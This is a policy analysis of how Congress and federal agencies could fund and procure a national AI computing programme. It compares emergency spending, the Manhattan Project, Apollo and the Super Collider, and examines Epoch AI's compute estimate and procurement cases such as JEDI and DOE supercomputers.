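Three weeks before the request, Trump had ordered federal agencies to adopt AI faster, and in a memorandum on 5 June he told the national security agencies to do the same. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) complains that the request contained no dedicated money for the software those orders called for. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy," with no further description. Military commands buy most of their AI software from the same accounts that pay for training and maintenance, and the war was draining those accounts. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military, and acknowledges the commercial interest, but the list of items in the request supports the complaint.

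None of the Pentagon's ten items mentions data centers or AI chips either. Some spending on them could be hidden in the $12.1 billion for classified programmes, but the $46 billion plan for AI computing stayed in the reconciliation package. The administration did not limit its request to the war, since it also asked for money for drones, a satellite data network and a railway station. It could have asked for a first installment of the AI money in the same way, but it did not present AI computing to Congress as an emergency. Perhaps officials still expected reconciliation to succeed, or thought that a large new programme would make the request even harder to pass.

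### What an emergency label does

Money that Congress designates as an emergency requirement does not count against its annual spending limits, whether those are caps in law or the totals it gives its appropriations committees. Appropriators can therefore use emergency money to fund a new programme without cutting existing ones.

The president usually also has to agree to the emergency designation. In March 2025 Trump refused to agree for about $2.9 billion of the emergency money Congress had provided, which made that money unavailable.

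Budget law defines an emergency as a need that is sudden, urgent, unforeseen and temporary. A federal AI programme would struggle to meet this definition because people have been predicting the need for years, and an agency that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying chips. But Congress applies the definition loosely. It designated billions of dollars for the 2000 census as emergency spending, although the Constitution requires a census every ten years. A senator can challenge a designation, and overcoming the challenge takes 60 votes. A supplemental needs 60 votes anyway, so the definition would not block an AI programme that had enough support in the Senate.

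The label also does nothing to create agreement, as the slow passage of the CHIPS Act shows.

### Would an AI programme move as fast?

The 2008 and 2020 laws passed quickly because legislators could see the damage and expected it to get worse within days. Even so, the House rejected the 2008 bank rescue once before the market's fall helped change members' minds. The war with Iran was just as visible, and 18 American service members had died by late July. But the Pentagon could keep fighting by taking money from training and maintenance, so members who voted no did not see an immediate disaster. A delay in buying AI chips would be even harder to notice, because the government would fall further behind the leading companies without causing bank failures or a shortage of hospital beds.

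Agreement between party leaders seems to matter more. The bank rescue would probably have died after the first House vote if either party's leaders had abandoned it. From January 2027 an AI supplemental would need the support of a Democratic Congress and a Republican president. That support is possible, since both parties backed the CHIPS Act and both chose members of the commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AI. But Democrats feared that paying for the Iran war would amount to approving it, and they might worry similarly about funding AI if they thought the president would use the system for surveillance or to help favored companies.

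They would then ask for conditions, as they did over Iran. Unlike reconciliation, a supplemental is not subject to the Byrd rule, so a bargain could include both money and rules on how the government tests and uses its models. Negotiating it might take months.

How quickly Washington could spend the money would depend on what it bought. The Treasury, the Small Business Administration and BARDA all relied on companies that were already operating. The fastest federal AI programme would do the same by renting computing from the few companies that own large clusters, perhaps on one standard contract, as the Treasury did with the banks. It could make a first award within weeks. If the government insisted on building its own secure sites, it would probably move at a pace closer to the CHIPS office's.

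### A predicted danger and a sudden shock

The main reason to doubt that Congress would treat AI as an emergency is that the danger usually cited, losing a race to China, is a forecast. Congress spends much more readily on disasters that have already begun. In September 2021, with Covid-19 killing more than a thousand Americans a day, the Biden administration proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for the next pandemic. Congress provided only a small part of that money, even though legislators were living through a pandemic at the time. They are unlikely to spend as much to prevent a disaster that has never happened.

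A shock could change this quickly. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress approved $40 billion in emergency money, twice what President Bush had first requested, and no member voted against it. Before the attacks, terrorism too was a danger that experts had warned about for years. A cyberattack that used AI to shut down power or payment systems might have a similar effect, as might clear proof that a Chinese model had overtaken every American one.

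But a shock might not lead to a federal training run. After an attack that used AI, many members might want to restrict the technology or spend the money on defending power grids and banks. A Chinese lead would be a stronger argument for building a larger model, but it would be less obvious to the public than an attack, and the companies and their critics might disagree for months about whether it was real. Congress might also decide that the quickest response was to help the American companies closest to catching up.

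Treasury officials wrote a plan for the banks in April 2008, before the crisis, and advocates of a federal AI programme could do the same. Preparing a draft law, a standard lease and a list of sites with available power would cost very little. The government could then probably sign contracts within about a month of an emergency vote, if companies had computing to spare. It would still have to wait for any data center not yet under construction.

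## The Manhattan Project, Apollo and the Super Collider

Advocates of a national AI effort usually take the Manhattan Project as their model, and sometimes the Apollo program. Almost no one in Congress who voted for the atomic bomb's funding knew about the bomb, while NASA had to defend the cost of the Moon landing in public every year. The Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, also depended on yearly votes, and Congress cancelled it in 1993 with about a fifth of the work done.

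### Paying for the atomic bomb

President Roosevelt approved full-scale work on the atomic bomb on 28 December 1942. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the effort, he acted on a report from Vannevar Bush, his chief science adviser, that itemized $500 million in spending. The project eventually cost more than four times that. Roosevelt didn't ask Congress for a new law, because the Army already had huge wartime appropriations for broadly worded purposes.

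Most of the money came from two of these, "Engineer Service, Army" and "Expediting Production." General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later wrote that its plans changed too quickly for a regular budget, so the War Department gave him money as he needed it. Pry (2010), in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*, quotes Groves's account at length.

By 1944 the project had outgrown this arrangement. Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall and Bush briefed House Speaker Sam Rayburn and the House majority and minority leaders, who approved at once. Four senators from both parties also learned of the project. The War Department told Rayburn where in the Army's bill it would put the money, and the House leaders told a few appropriators not to question those items. Everyone else voted on the bill without knowing that it funded the project. Statecraft's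 *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson, puts the hidden sum at $800 million. Edmondson read the floor debates and found no real discussion of it.

The Manhattan Project received about $2.3 billion in all and had spent $2.19 billion by the end of 1946, equal to about 1 percent of U.S. GDP in 1945.

Keeping the project secret from Congress was becoming difficult well before the first bomb exploded. In February 1945 the War Department asked a House subcommittee to let it move more money into "Expediting Production." Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, told the members in closed session that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far and declined to answer several other questions. They did not object, but Albert Engel, a Republican appropriator who liked to inspect military sites for waste, threatened to demand an investigation.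 The House was due to debate the subcommittee's report within days. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Patterson (1945) recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads and housing, in the hope that it would satisfy him "for the time being."

Patterson also noted that 120,000 people worked at the project's sites and that members of Congress were hearing about it from constituents. Senator Harry Truman's committee on wartime waste had tried to visit the plutonium works in Washington state, but the War Department refused. Engel eventually got a tour of the Tennessee site. The arrangement therefore lasted only because a few suspicious members agreed to wait during a war that most of them expected to win soon.

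### Could Congress hide such a sum again?

The United States now has permanent secret budgets, and they are large enough to pay for a frontier AI cluster. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $131.9 billion for intelligence. Of that, $81.9 billion is for the National Intelligence Program, which funds the CIA and other agencies' strategic intelligence (ODNI, *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program*, 2026). The other $50 billion is for intelligence that directly supports military operations (Department of War, *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*).

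A $50 billion cluster would take up 38 percent of that total in one year, or about 13 percent a year if officials spread the cost over three, which looks manageable. The military intelligence request alone rose by $16.4 billion between fiscal 2026 and 2027, and the Pentagon published no breakdown. There is no sign that the increase is related to AI, but $16.4 billion a year for three years would roughly pay for a gigawatt-scale data center.

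Congress also tends to give the intelligence agencies what they request. It appropriated $73.3 billion for the National Intelligence Program in fiscal 2025, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025). The request was $73.4 billion.

However, more people would know than in 1944, when Congress had no intelligence committees. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) explains that agencies must now justify each national program to the House and Senate intelligence committees in classified budget books. For the Pentagon's most sensitive projects, known as special access programs, the secretary of defense can withhold details from most members of the defense committees and inform only each committee's chair and senior minority member. That is close to the 1944 arrangement, except that Congress has written it into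 law.

It is unclear whether those members would keep quiet. Pry suggests that today's partisanship might make the necessary trust impossible, even against an equally grave threat. People in Congress told Edmondson much the same, and blamed the incentive to seek media attention. Edmondson was less sure, because senior members of the security committees tend to guard what they know. Congress's trust in the administration may matter more than the risk of leaks. In 1944 the leaders of both parties accepted Stimson's word that the money was necessary, and the Democrats who will lead Congress from January 2027 are unlikely to trust this administration that way on AI.

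The site would be hard to conceal. Epoch AI tracks the construction of large data centers through satellite images and building permits, and an order for tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips would show up in Nvidia's sales. But large data centers are now common, so if a company built the cluster under its own name, with the government as a secret customer, outsiders would probably misunderstand its purpose. The wartime plants, by contrast, attracted attention partly because so many people worked at them and nobody could say what they made.

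So Congress could plausibly fund one cluster in secret if the leaders of both parties wanted to. A programme costing more than $100 billion a year would be far harder to hide, because it would nearly double the published intelligence totals.

### Apollo's yearly votes

President Kennedy asked Congress to fund a Moon landing on 25 May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person in orbit. Congress provided the first money that August, and NASA awarded the first major Apollo contract, for the spacecraft's guidance system, the same month. No law committed the whole cost, so NASA had to seek a new appropriation every year. The table covers all of NASA, of which Apollo was the largest part.

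| Fiscal year | NASA appropriation ($bn) | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.96 | – |
| 1962 | 1.83 | +89% |
| 1963 | 3.67 | +101% |
| 1964 | 5.10 | +39% |
| 1965 | 5.25 | +3% |
| 1966 | 5.18 | −1% |
| 1967 | 4.97 | −4% |
| 1968 | 4.59 | −8% |
| 1969 | 4.00 | −13% |

Appropriations grew more than fivefold in three years, even though Congress voted on them every year. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, a history of the program's early years, links this growth to the perceived Soviet threat. It credits NASA's administrator, James Webb, with sustaining the effort afterwards through good relations with Lyndon Johnson and key members of Congress.

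But growth almost stopped after 1964, and the decline began in fiscal 1966. By fiscal 1969, which ended three weeks before the first Moon landing, NASA's appropriation was 24 percent below its peak. *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the lunar missions, links the tighter budgets to Johnson's social programs and the Vietnam War. Apollo suffered little compared with some other programs, but NASA postponed its plans for what would follow.

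Some decline in NASA's budget was natural, because the agency had finished building its launch sites and most of its rockets. An AI programme's spending needs would not fall in the same way. If the cost of frontier runs keeps rising, the government would need its largest appropriations late in the programme, the stage at which enthusiasm for Apollo was already fading.

Estimates of Apollo's peak share of the budget vary with what they count. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts Apollo alone at 2.2 percent of federal spending in its peak year, compared with 1 percent for the Manhattan Project. CBS News' *Apollo 11* gives 4.4 percent for all of NASA in 1966. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* gives 5.3 percent for 1965, a figure that probably excludes Social Security and other trust funds from total spending,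 as the main budget did at the time. The Congressional Research Service found that both projects peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP.

The total depends just as much on definitions. The Congressional Research Service put Apollo at $98 billion in 2008 dollars. In *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, Dreier (2026) estimates that reaching the first landing cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars, enough for five or six gigawatt-scale data centers. Inflation explains only part of the gap, because Dreier's accounting for The Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, also includes related work such as the Gemini flights and uses NASA's own price index.

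### How Congress cancelled the Super Collider

Physicists wanted the collider to smash protons together at higher energies than any existing machine, in a 54-mile circular tunnel. President Reagan endorsed it in January 1987, and Congress provided the first construction money in 1989.

The Department of Energy's estimate of the Super Collider's cost rose from $5.3 billion in 1987 to $8.25 billion in 1991, according to the General Accounting Office's *Superconducting Super Collider Cost and Schedule* (1993). In 1989 a department official had said that the government would build the collider for $5.9 billion or not at all, according to AIP's *Looking Back* (1993). By autumn 1993 the energy secretary expected it to cost just under $11 billion.

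Auditors also found that the department had no working system for tracking the total cost. The General Accounting Office's *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule* projected that design and conventional construction would cost $630 million more than the planned $1.25 billion, a 50 percent overrun. The department intended to hold the total down by dropping or delaying components, which would have made the machine less useful to scientists.

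The Manhattan Project's cost had grown by even more, but few members of Congress knew enough to complain. The collider's supporters had to defend every increase before the next appropriation. The House voted to stop the project in June 1992, and the Senate rescued it. A year later the House tried again:

- On 24 June 1993 it voted 280 to 150 to end construction, as recorded in AIP's *House Roll Call Vote on Cancellation of Superconducting Super Collider* (1993).
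- The Senate again supported the collider, and negotiators from the two chambers agreed on a bill with the full $640 million for another year of work.
- On 19 October the House sent the negotiators back with orders to kill the project, by 282 votes to 143 (AIP's *House Vote on Termination of the SSC* (1993)).
- The negotiators gave in two days later. The Senate approved the revised bill by 89 to 11, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Measure to Kill Super Collider Goes to Clinton*, and the $640 million went toward closing the project down.

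President Clinton signed the bill on 29 October and called the loss "serious," as Deseret News' *Clinton reluctantly kills super collider project* (1993) reports. The federal government and Texas had spent about $2 billion, and crews had dug 10 to 14 miles of tunnel, according to differing newspaper reports.

Few critics attacked the science. The deficit dominated politics that year, and many new members had promised to cut spending. Of the 113 first-term representatives who voted in October, 81 opposed the collider. In AIP's view, the supporters also made a tactical mistake. They kept opponents off the negotiating committee and then funded the project in full, which turned the final House vote into a fight over whether a few appropriators could overrule everyone else.

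The collider's benefits were also too concentrated. About 25 states had competed for the site, so many members of Congress could hope for construction jobs until the Department of Energy chose Texas in 1988. The space station had similar cost problems but supported more jobs in more places, and the House saved the station by one vote the day before voting against the collider.

A federal AI cluster would share several of these weaknesses. Most of its construction jobs would be in one state, its cost would be hard to predict, and few members of Congress could explain what it was for. Splitting it among several states would win more votes but make it harder to use all the chips for one training run. The Pentagon similarly planned to spread its AI Arsenal over several sites.

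Cancelling a cluster would waste less money, however, because AI companies would probably buy a half-built data center with a power connection, while nobody else needed the Super Collider's unfinished tunnel in Texas. A sale would protect taxpayers, but the prospect of one might also make it easier for Congress to vote for cancellation.

The table compares the three projects on the same intervals as the CHIPS Act and the emergency laws.

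| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Super Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval or proposal | December 1942 | May 1961 | January 1987 |
| Proposal to law | no new law needed at first | under 3 months | about 32 months |
| Law to first award | contractors already at work | same month | contractor already hired |
| First award to working result | 31 months from approval to first test | 95 months | never |
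| Largest sum in one law | about $0.8bn | $5.25bn, for all of NASA | $0.64bn, for the shutdown |

### Epoch AI's calculation

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, published by Epoch AI in July 2025, Berg and Ho (2025) used the Manhattan Project and Apollo to estimate how large a national AI effort could become. They concluded that it could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, by the end of 2027. That was about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4 and 500 times the largest run known when they wrote.

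Manhattan Project spending peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion a year in the mid-2025 economy. NASA spending peaked at 0.8 percent, or about $244 billion, but that includes everything the agency did. Counting only Apollo would lower the figure to the Manhattan Project's level.

Berg and Ho then worked out what $244 billion a year for three years would buy:

| Step | Result |
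|---|---|
| Three years of spending | $732bn |
| 80 percent of it goes on computing hardware | $586bn |
| Chips improve by 30 percent a year for the same price | equivalent to $779bn of 2025 chips |
| Each dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second | 1.7 × 10²² per second |
| Less precise arithmetic doubles the speed | 3.4 × 10²² per second |
| Training achieves 40 percent of the theoretical speed | 1.4 × 10²² per second |
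| The run lasts 100 days | 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations |

Their second method projected Nvidia's sales to American buyers, without considering the government's budget. It implied computing power equal to about 27 million H100s, the standard Nvidia chip of 2023 and 2024. They calculated that if a single project controlled all of it for 100 days, the run could reach 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Applying the first method's assumptions about speed to 27 million H100s gives a little under 2 × 10²⁹, so the two methods agree fairly well, and the headline figure lies between them.

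Finally, Berg and Ho estimated that the 27 million chip equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City's average consumption. They acknowledged that large power plants have typically taken about five years to build. But companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and Berg and Ho thought the government could direct enough of it to one place.

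Epoch AI's newer data can be used to check this. The Anthropic-Amazon data center at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and a capital cost of $35 billion. At that price, $732 billion would buy 21 such sites, equivalent to nearly 15 million H100s. The first method implies about 17 million, so its cost assumptions look reasonable. But the 21 sites would need about 23 gigawatts, three times the estimated 7.4 gigawatts, for little more than half as much computing. Newer chips use less power than the Amazon chips at New Carlisle, but they would have to be nearly six times as efficient to close the gap. Electricity could therefore limit a project much sooner than Berg and Ho expected.

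### Updating the estimate for 2026

The dollar figures should be about 8 percent higher, which makes little difference to a calculation this rough. GDP was $30.5 trillion a year in the second quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* (2025). Growth rates from the bureau's later releases, and the 5.6 percent for the third quarter of 2026 in TrendForce's *United States* (2026), bring it to about $32.9 trillion. The Manhattan share is now about $132 billion a year and the NASA share about $263 billion.

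The passage of time matters more. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of was for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, and used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The projected run would be 400 times larger. Labs no longer publish such figures, and some newer runs are probably bigger. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, guessed that Anthropic used around 10²⁷ operations for Claude Mythos, and a forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts the largest models of 2026 at 1.3 × 10²⁷. Even by the higher estimate, the projected run would be about 150 times larger, with 13 months left before Epoch AI's date.

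No national project has begun, so the date is already out of reach. A project that started spending in January 2027 and took three years, as in the original calculation, would be ready for its training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations at the end of 2029. The government would reach that scale before private companies only if their growth slowed. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that rate continued from Grok 4, a private company would reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations in spring 2029. At threefold a year, it would get there at the end of 2030, a year after the government.

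It also depends on pooling the private sector's computing. Berg and Ho assumed that the project would do this, and estimated that pooling alone would multiply the largest project's computing by four or five and bring progress forward by about a year. Pooling needs less new construction than the rest of the plan, but the government would need the companies' consent or a legal power to compel them. Pooling would also affect many businesses that don't train frontier models, because the five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*.

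Berg and Ho acknowledged that they assumed "ample investment and political support" and did not model the price increases that such a large buyer would cause. A war over Taiwan might create the political will for a project while cutting off its supply of chips. Engineers would also need time for intermediate experiments before attempting a run hundreds of times larger than any previous one.

### What a share of GDP can tell Congress

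A share of GDP is a reasonable measure of what the economy can bear. The United States has twice spent 0.4 percent of its output on a single technical project without obvious economic damage, once during a world war. There is little reason to think $132 billion a year would be unaffordable now, if the chips and electricity were available.

A project's cost as a share of GDP is a poor guide to whether Congress will fund it. In 1993 the House refused the Super Collider $640 million, about 0.01 percent of GDP. The country could easily have afforded it, but Congress cancelled the project because members wanted to be seen cutting spending.

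Congress also controls less of the economy through its annual bills than it did in the 1960s. NASA received 6.6 percent of discretionary spending in 1966, according to CBS News. The same share of today's discretionary spending, roughly $1.85 trillion a year, would be about $122 billion, less than half of what the GDP comparison suggests. Even that would be almost 15 times the budget of the Department of Energy's Office of Science, and appropriators would have to take it from other programs, raise their total or designate it as emergency spending.

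## Procurement rules in two computing programmes

An agency can take years to buy a computer after Congress has provided the money. In July 2018 the Pentagon invited bids for JEDI, a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Protests and lawsuits led the Pentagon to cancel it, and the replacement contracts did not begin until December 2022. The Department of Energy took almost as long to buy and install Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, even without a comparable legal fight. In 2025 the department tried a faster method, in which technology companies pay part of the cost and share the machine.

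### From an appropriation to a signed contract

Most federal agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a rulebook of about 2,000 pages before the Trump administration began rewriting it. Its basic principle, set by the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, is that agencies must normally let every qualified company compete. Officials write down what they need, publish a request for proposals, score the bids against criteria announced in advance, and explain the result to the losing bidders.

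The law allows exceptions to competitive bidding. An agency can buy from one company if no other can meet the need, but this would be hard to argue for an AI cluster, since several companies sell the chips and several more rent out finished clusters. In an emergency, officials can limit the number of bidders, though they can't justify this with poor planning or expiring funds. They must still approach as many bidders as practicable, and the contract normally can't last more than a year. The broadest exception lets the head of an agency skip competition in the public interest after giving Congress 30 days' notice. Agencies rarely use this exception, but it would let a defense secretary who already had the money choose a company within weeks to build a cluster.

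A company that objects to the terms or the result can protest to GAO, which has 100 days to decide. If the company protests within about ten days of an award, the agency must normally stop work until GAO decides, although the agency's head can override the pause for urgent reasons. The company can also sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which has no deadline to decide. A lawsuit does not stop work automatically, but a judge can order a halt.

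The last step is security accreditation. Before a system handles government data, an official must accept its risks in writing. Commercial cloud services first go through a government-wide review called FedRAMP, and the Pentagon adds stricter levels for sensitive and secret data. Buildings that handle the most sensitive intelligence need a separate inspection. For a new data center, much of this work comes at the end, when expensive chips may already be sitting in the building.

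### How JEDI failed

The Pentagon wanted a single winner for JEDI because it expected that to be the fastest way to adopt the technology, according to a Reuters timeline published by Euronews (2021). It planned to choose the winner in September 2018, about two months after requesting proposals. The $10 billion was a ceiling on ten years of orders, and the Pentagon guaranteed the winner only $1 million. But the losers had good reason to fight because they might be shut out of much of the Pentagon's cloud business for a decade.

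| Period | Cause of delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| August to November 2018 | Oracle protested to GAO, partly against the single-winner plan | GAO rejected the protest after 100 days |
| December 2018 to July 2019 | Oracle sued, and the Pentagon investigated a conflict of interest involving Amazon | The court ruled against Oracle |
| August to October 2019 | The new defense secretary, Mark Esper, reviewed the programme | Microsoft won on 25 October |
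| November 2019 to April 2020 | Amazon sued | A judge halted work in February |
| April to September 2020 | The Pentagon reconsidered the bids | It chose Microsoft again |
| September 2020 to July 2021 | Amazon's suit continued | The Pentagon cancelled the contract |

Oracle argued in part that officials had skewed the process toward Amazon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Defense's JEDI Cloud*. The judge agreed with Oracle that the Pentagon had not properly justified choosing a single winner, but Oracle could not have won anyway because it had too few accredited data centers when it bid. Oracle took the case to an appeals court and petitioned the Supreme Court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawmakers Mull Pentagon Contracting 'Remedy' After JEDI Blunder*. IBM also filed a protest, without success.

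Amazon's case was more dangerous to the Pentagon. The company had been the favorite, and it claimed that it had lost the contract because of President Trump's hostility toward its founder, Jeff Bezos. The judge who halted the work found that officials had probably misjudged one part of Microsoft's bid. In April 2020 the Pentagon's inspector general found no evidence of White House interference, but investigators could not fully review the question because the White House had restricted access to witnesses (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon cancels disputed JEDI cloud contract with Microsoft*, 2021).

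A year later the judge refused to dismiss key parts of Amazon's suit. The Pentagon said in May 2021 that it had to reconsider its options, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *DoD ends $10 billion deal with Microsoft for new cloud contract*. It cancelled JEDI on 6 July. The official reasons, quoted in Janes' *Pentagon cancels JEDI cloud computing contract*, were "evolving requirements, increased cloud conversancy, and industry advances." This explanation left out the lawsuit, but it was probably true, because the technology had changed in the almost three years since the request for proposals.

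The replacement, the Joint Warfighter Cloud Capability (JWCC), abandoned the single-winner approach. The Pentagon first planned to divide the work between Microsoft and Amazon (Nix and Capaccio, 2021, *Pentagon discards $10 billion cloud deal awarded to Microsoft*). On 7 December 2022, it signed contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, with a combined ceiling of $9 billion. Military offices now choose among the four for each order. Because the contracts included every major bidder except IBM, nobody had much reason to sue.

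The Pentagon can easily share cloud work this way because it has thousands of separate uses for cloud services. A frontier training run needs most of its chips in one place, so the government would probably have to pick one builder. The losers would have as much reason to sue as Amazon did, and a president who had publicly praised one AI company or attacked another would give them another argument.

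The government could shorten delays from legal challenges by signing contracts with several cluster owners in advance and then placing one very large order. Companies can usually challenge such orders only at GAO, so the delay should be about three months instead of years. The order would have to fit within the contract's scope and ceiling, and JWCC's $9 billion ceiling is too low for a gigawatt-scale cluster.

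### Buying Frontier

The Department of Energy requested proposals for Frontier in April 2018, as part of a competition for up to three supercomputers worth up to $1.8 billion. It announced in May 2019 that Cray would build the machine with AMD chips, under a contract worth more than $600 million. Technicians installed most of it in the second half of 2021, and in May 2022 it became the first machine on the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers, to exceed a billion billion calculations per second. It did not open to general scientific users until April 2023.

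Engineering took up most of the time after the award. The department had ordered a machine that nobody could yet build, and AMD still had to finish the chips. The department also faced less legal risk than the Pentagon. A contractor, UT-Battelle, runs Oak Ridge and buys equipment for it, and GAO generally does not hear protests against purchases by such contractors.

Discovery, the next large machine at Oak Ridge, is following a similar schedule. The laboratory requested proposals in mid-2024, and the department announced the winners, HPE and AMD, in October 2025. The department expects delivery in 2028 and operation in 2029, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion AI supercomputer partnership with AMD* (2025), which republished a Reuters report.

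### Machines that companies help pay for

Discovery was one of nine supercomputers the department announced in a single week in October 2025 (Zhang, 2025, *DOE to Build Nine New Supercomputers at National Labs*).

| Laboratory | Machine | Main companies | AI chips | Date promised in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | Lux | AMD | over 4,000 | early 2026 |
| Oak Ridge | Discovery | HPE, AMD | – | 2028 |
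| Argonne | Equinox | Nvidia, Oracle | 10,000 | 2026 |
| Argonne | Solstice | Nvidia, Oracle | 100,000 | none |
| Argonne | Minerva, Janus and Tara | Nvidia | – | – |
| Los Alamos | Mission and Vision | HPE, Nvidia | – | 2027 |

Lux was the first example of what the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) calls a new partnership model, in which the department and a company both invest and both use the computer. Officials said this could cut the time to set up a supercomputer "from years to months." In the same announcement, they described Discovery as a competitive procurement but did not mention a competition for Lux. Cherney (2025), in *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership*, reports that an official told Reuters the two machines would be the first of many such partnerships.

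The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, or OLCF, operates Lux for the department and has published some of the terms. Half of the annual computing time, 1.75 million node-hours, goes to the Genesis Mission. A node is a server with eight AI chips. The other half is for paying users. AMD uses some of it for development and testing and offers some to partners, who must buy at least 175,000 node-hours over six months, enough to run about 40 nodes continuously.

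These terms do not show how much AMD contributed. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing researcher, understands that AMD buys time on the machine from the laboratory for roughly what it costs to provide. If so, the government may be paying for much of the machine at first and recovering part of the money later. The department gave only a combined figure of more than $1 billion in public and private investment for Lux and Discovery.

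Lux missed its planned date but was still delivered quickly. In July 2026 it was under construction, and the first projects were due to start in October, according to StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer*. On 16 November it entered the Top500 in 14th place. Four days later, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) described it as the first Genesis supercomputer to go live, which implies that Equinox had not yet opened.

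Congress had already funded these purchases or was funding them each year, so the table starts with the request for proposals instead of a law.

| | JEDI and its replacement | Frontier | Lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for proposals | July 2018 | April 2018 | none announced |
| First award or deal | October 2019, later cancelled | May 2019 | October 2025 |
| Working result | December 2022, under new contracts | May 2022 | November 2026 |
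| First award to working result | 37 months | 37 months | 13 months |
| Size of the decision | up to $10bn, then up to $9bn | over $0.6bn | part of a $1bn total |

Lux took about a third as long as Frontier after the deal, but the contract may explain only some of the difference. AMD was already selling the chips used in Lux, but was still developing those for Frontier. Lux is also much smaller, and the department and AMD must have negotiated for some time before they announced the deal. A conventional competition for a small machine with chips already on sale might have been fairly quick too.

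Lux is also far too small for a frontier run. OLCF gives its theoretical speed for AI training as 20 billion billion operations per second. Even if the department took over AMD's half, Lux running at 40 percent of that speed would need about two years to match the computation used to train Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI knows of.

Solstice would have about 25 times as many chips as Lux, each of similar speed, so it could do the same computation in about a month. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) also promised that researchers would use the Argonne machines to train "new frontier models" for open science. If each chip needs about two kilowatts, including cooling, Solstice would draw 200 megawatts. At $50 billion a gigawatt, it would cost $10 billion, more than the Office of Science receives in a year, so someone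 else would have to pay for most of it. Lockwood notes that it is unclear who will pay or where the machine will be.

The Los Alamos machines depend on future appropriations, according to Zhang. The Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) still described them as plans in July 2026.

### Who questioned the partnerships

Public criticism was mild and mostly indirect. Spokespeople for the laboratories would not tell Zhang how much the companies or the government were paying. Without those figures, nobody outside the deals can judge whether half of Lux's time is a fair return on AMD's investment, or whether Nvidia would have offered better terms.

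Senator Elizabeth Warren raised the broader problem of competition in an April 2026 letter to the energy and defense secretaries, released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). She focused on Nvidia's purchase of SchedMD, which develops Slurm, the software that many supercomputers use to schedule work. According to the letter, Nvidia's chips already power more than 76 percent of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and Warren feared that the company could use Slurm to put rival chips at a disadvantage. In the letter, she urged the departments to preserve competition as they invested in new machines but did not challenge the 2025 partnerships.

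The partnerships create a similar risk of dependence. A company that helps pay for a federal computer has a good chance of supplying the next one, because scientists will have written their software for its chips. The department reduced this risk by making deals with both AMD and Nvidia, and it still held a competition for its largest purchase at Oak Ridge. At the scale of a frontier cluster, the department might have only one partner, and switching would be much harder.

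### Contracts outside the rulebook

The Pentagon can also avoid the FAR through other transaction agreements. Officials and a company negotiate these from what GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) calls a "blank sheet of paper," without the usual clauses on accounting and intellectual property. Congress first allowed them for defense research in 1989 and later extended them to prototypes and production. The Pentagon committed $1.8 billion through them in fiscal 2016 and more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024.

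To use one for a prototype, the Pentagon must meet at least one of four conditions:

- a nontraditional defense contractor or nonprofit research institution takes part;
- all the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors;
- the companies pay a share of the cost;
- a senior official approves the deal because of exceptional circumstances.

Large technology companies can easily qualify as "nontraditional" contractors, since the term depends on how a company has done business with the Pentagon, not on its size. GAO lists Microsoft as a nontraditional contractor that received $1.7 billion over four years. The definition of a prototype also includes new military uses of commercial technology. In June 2025 the Pentagon used one of these agreements to give OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million for prototype AI systems.

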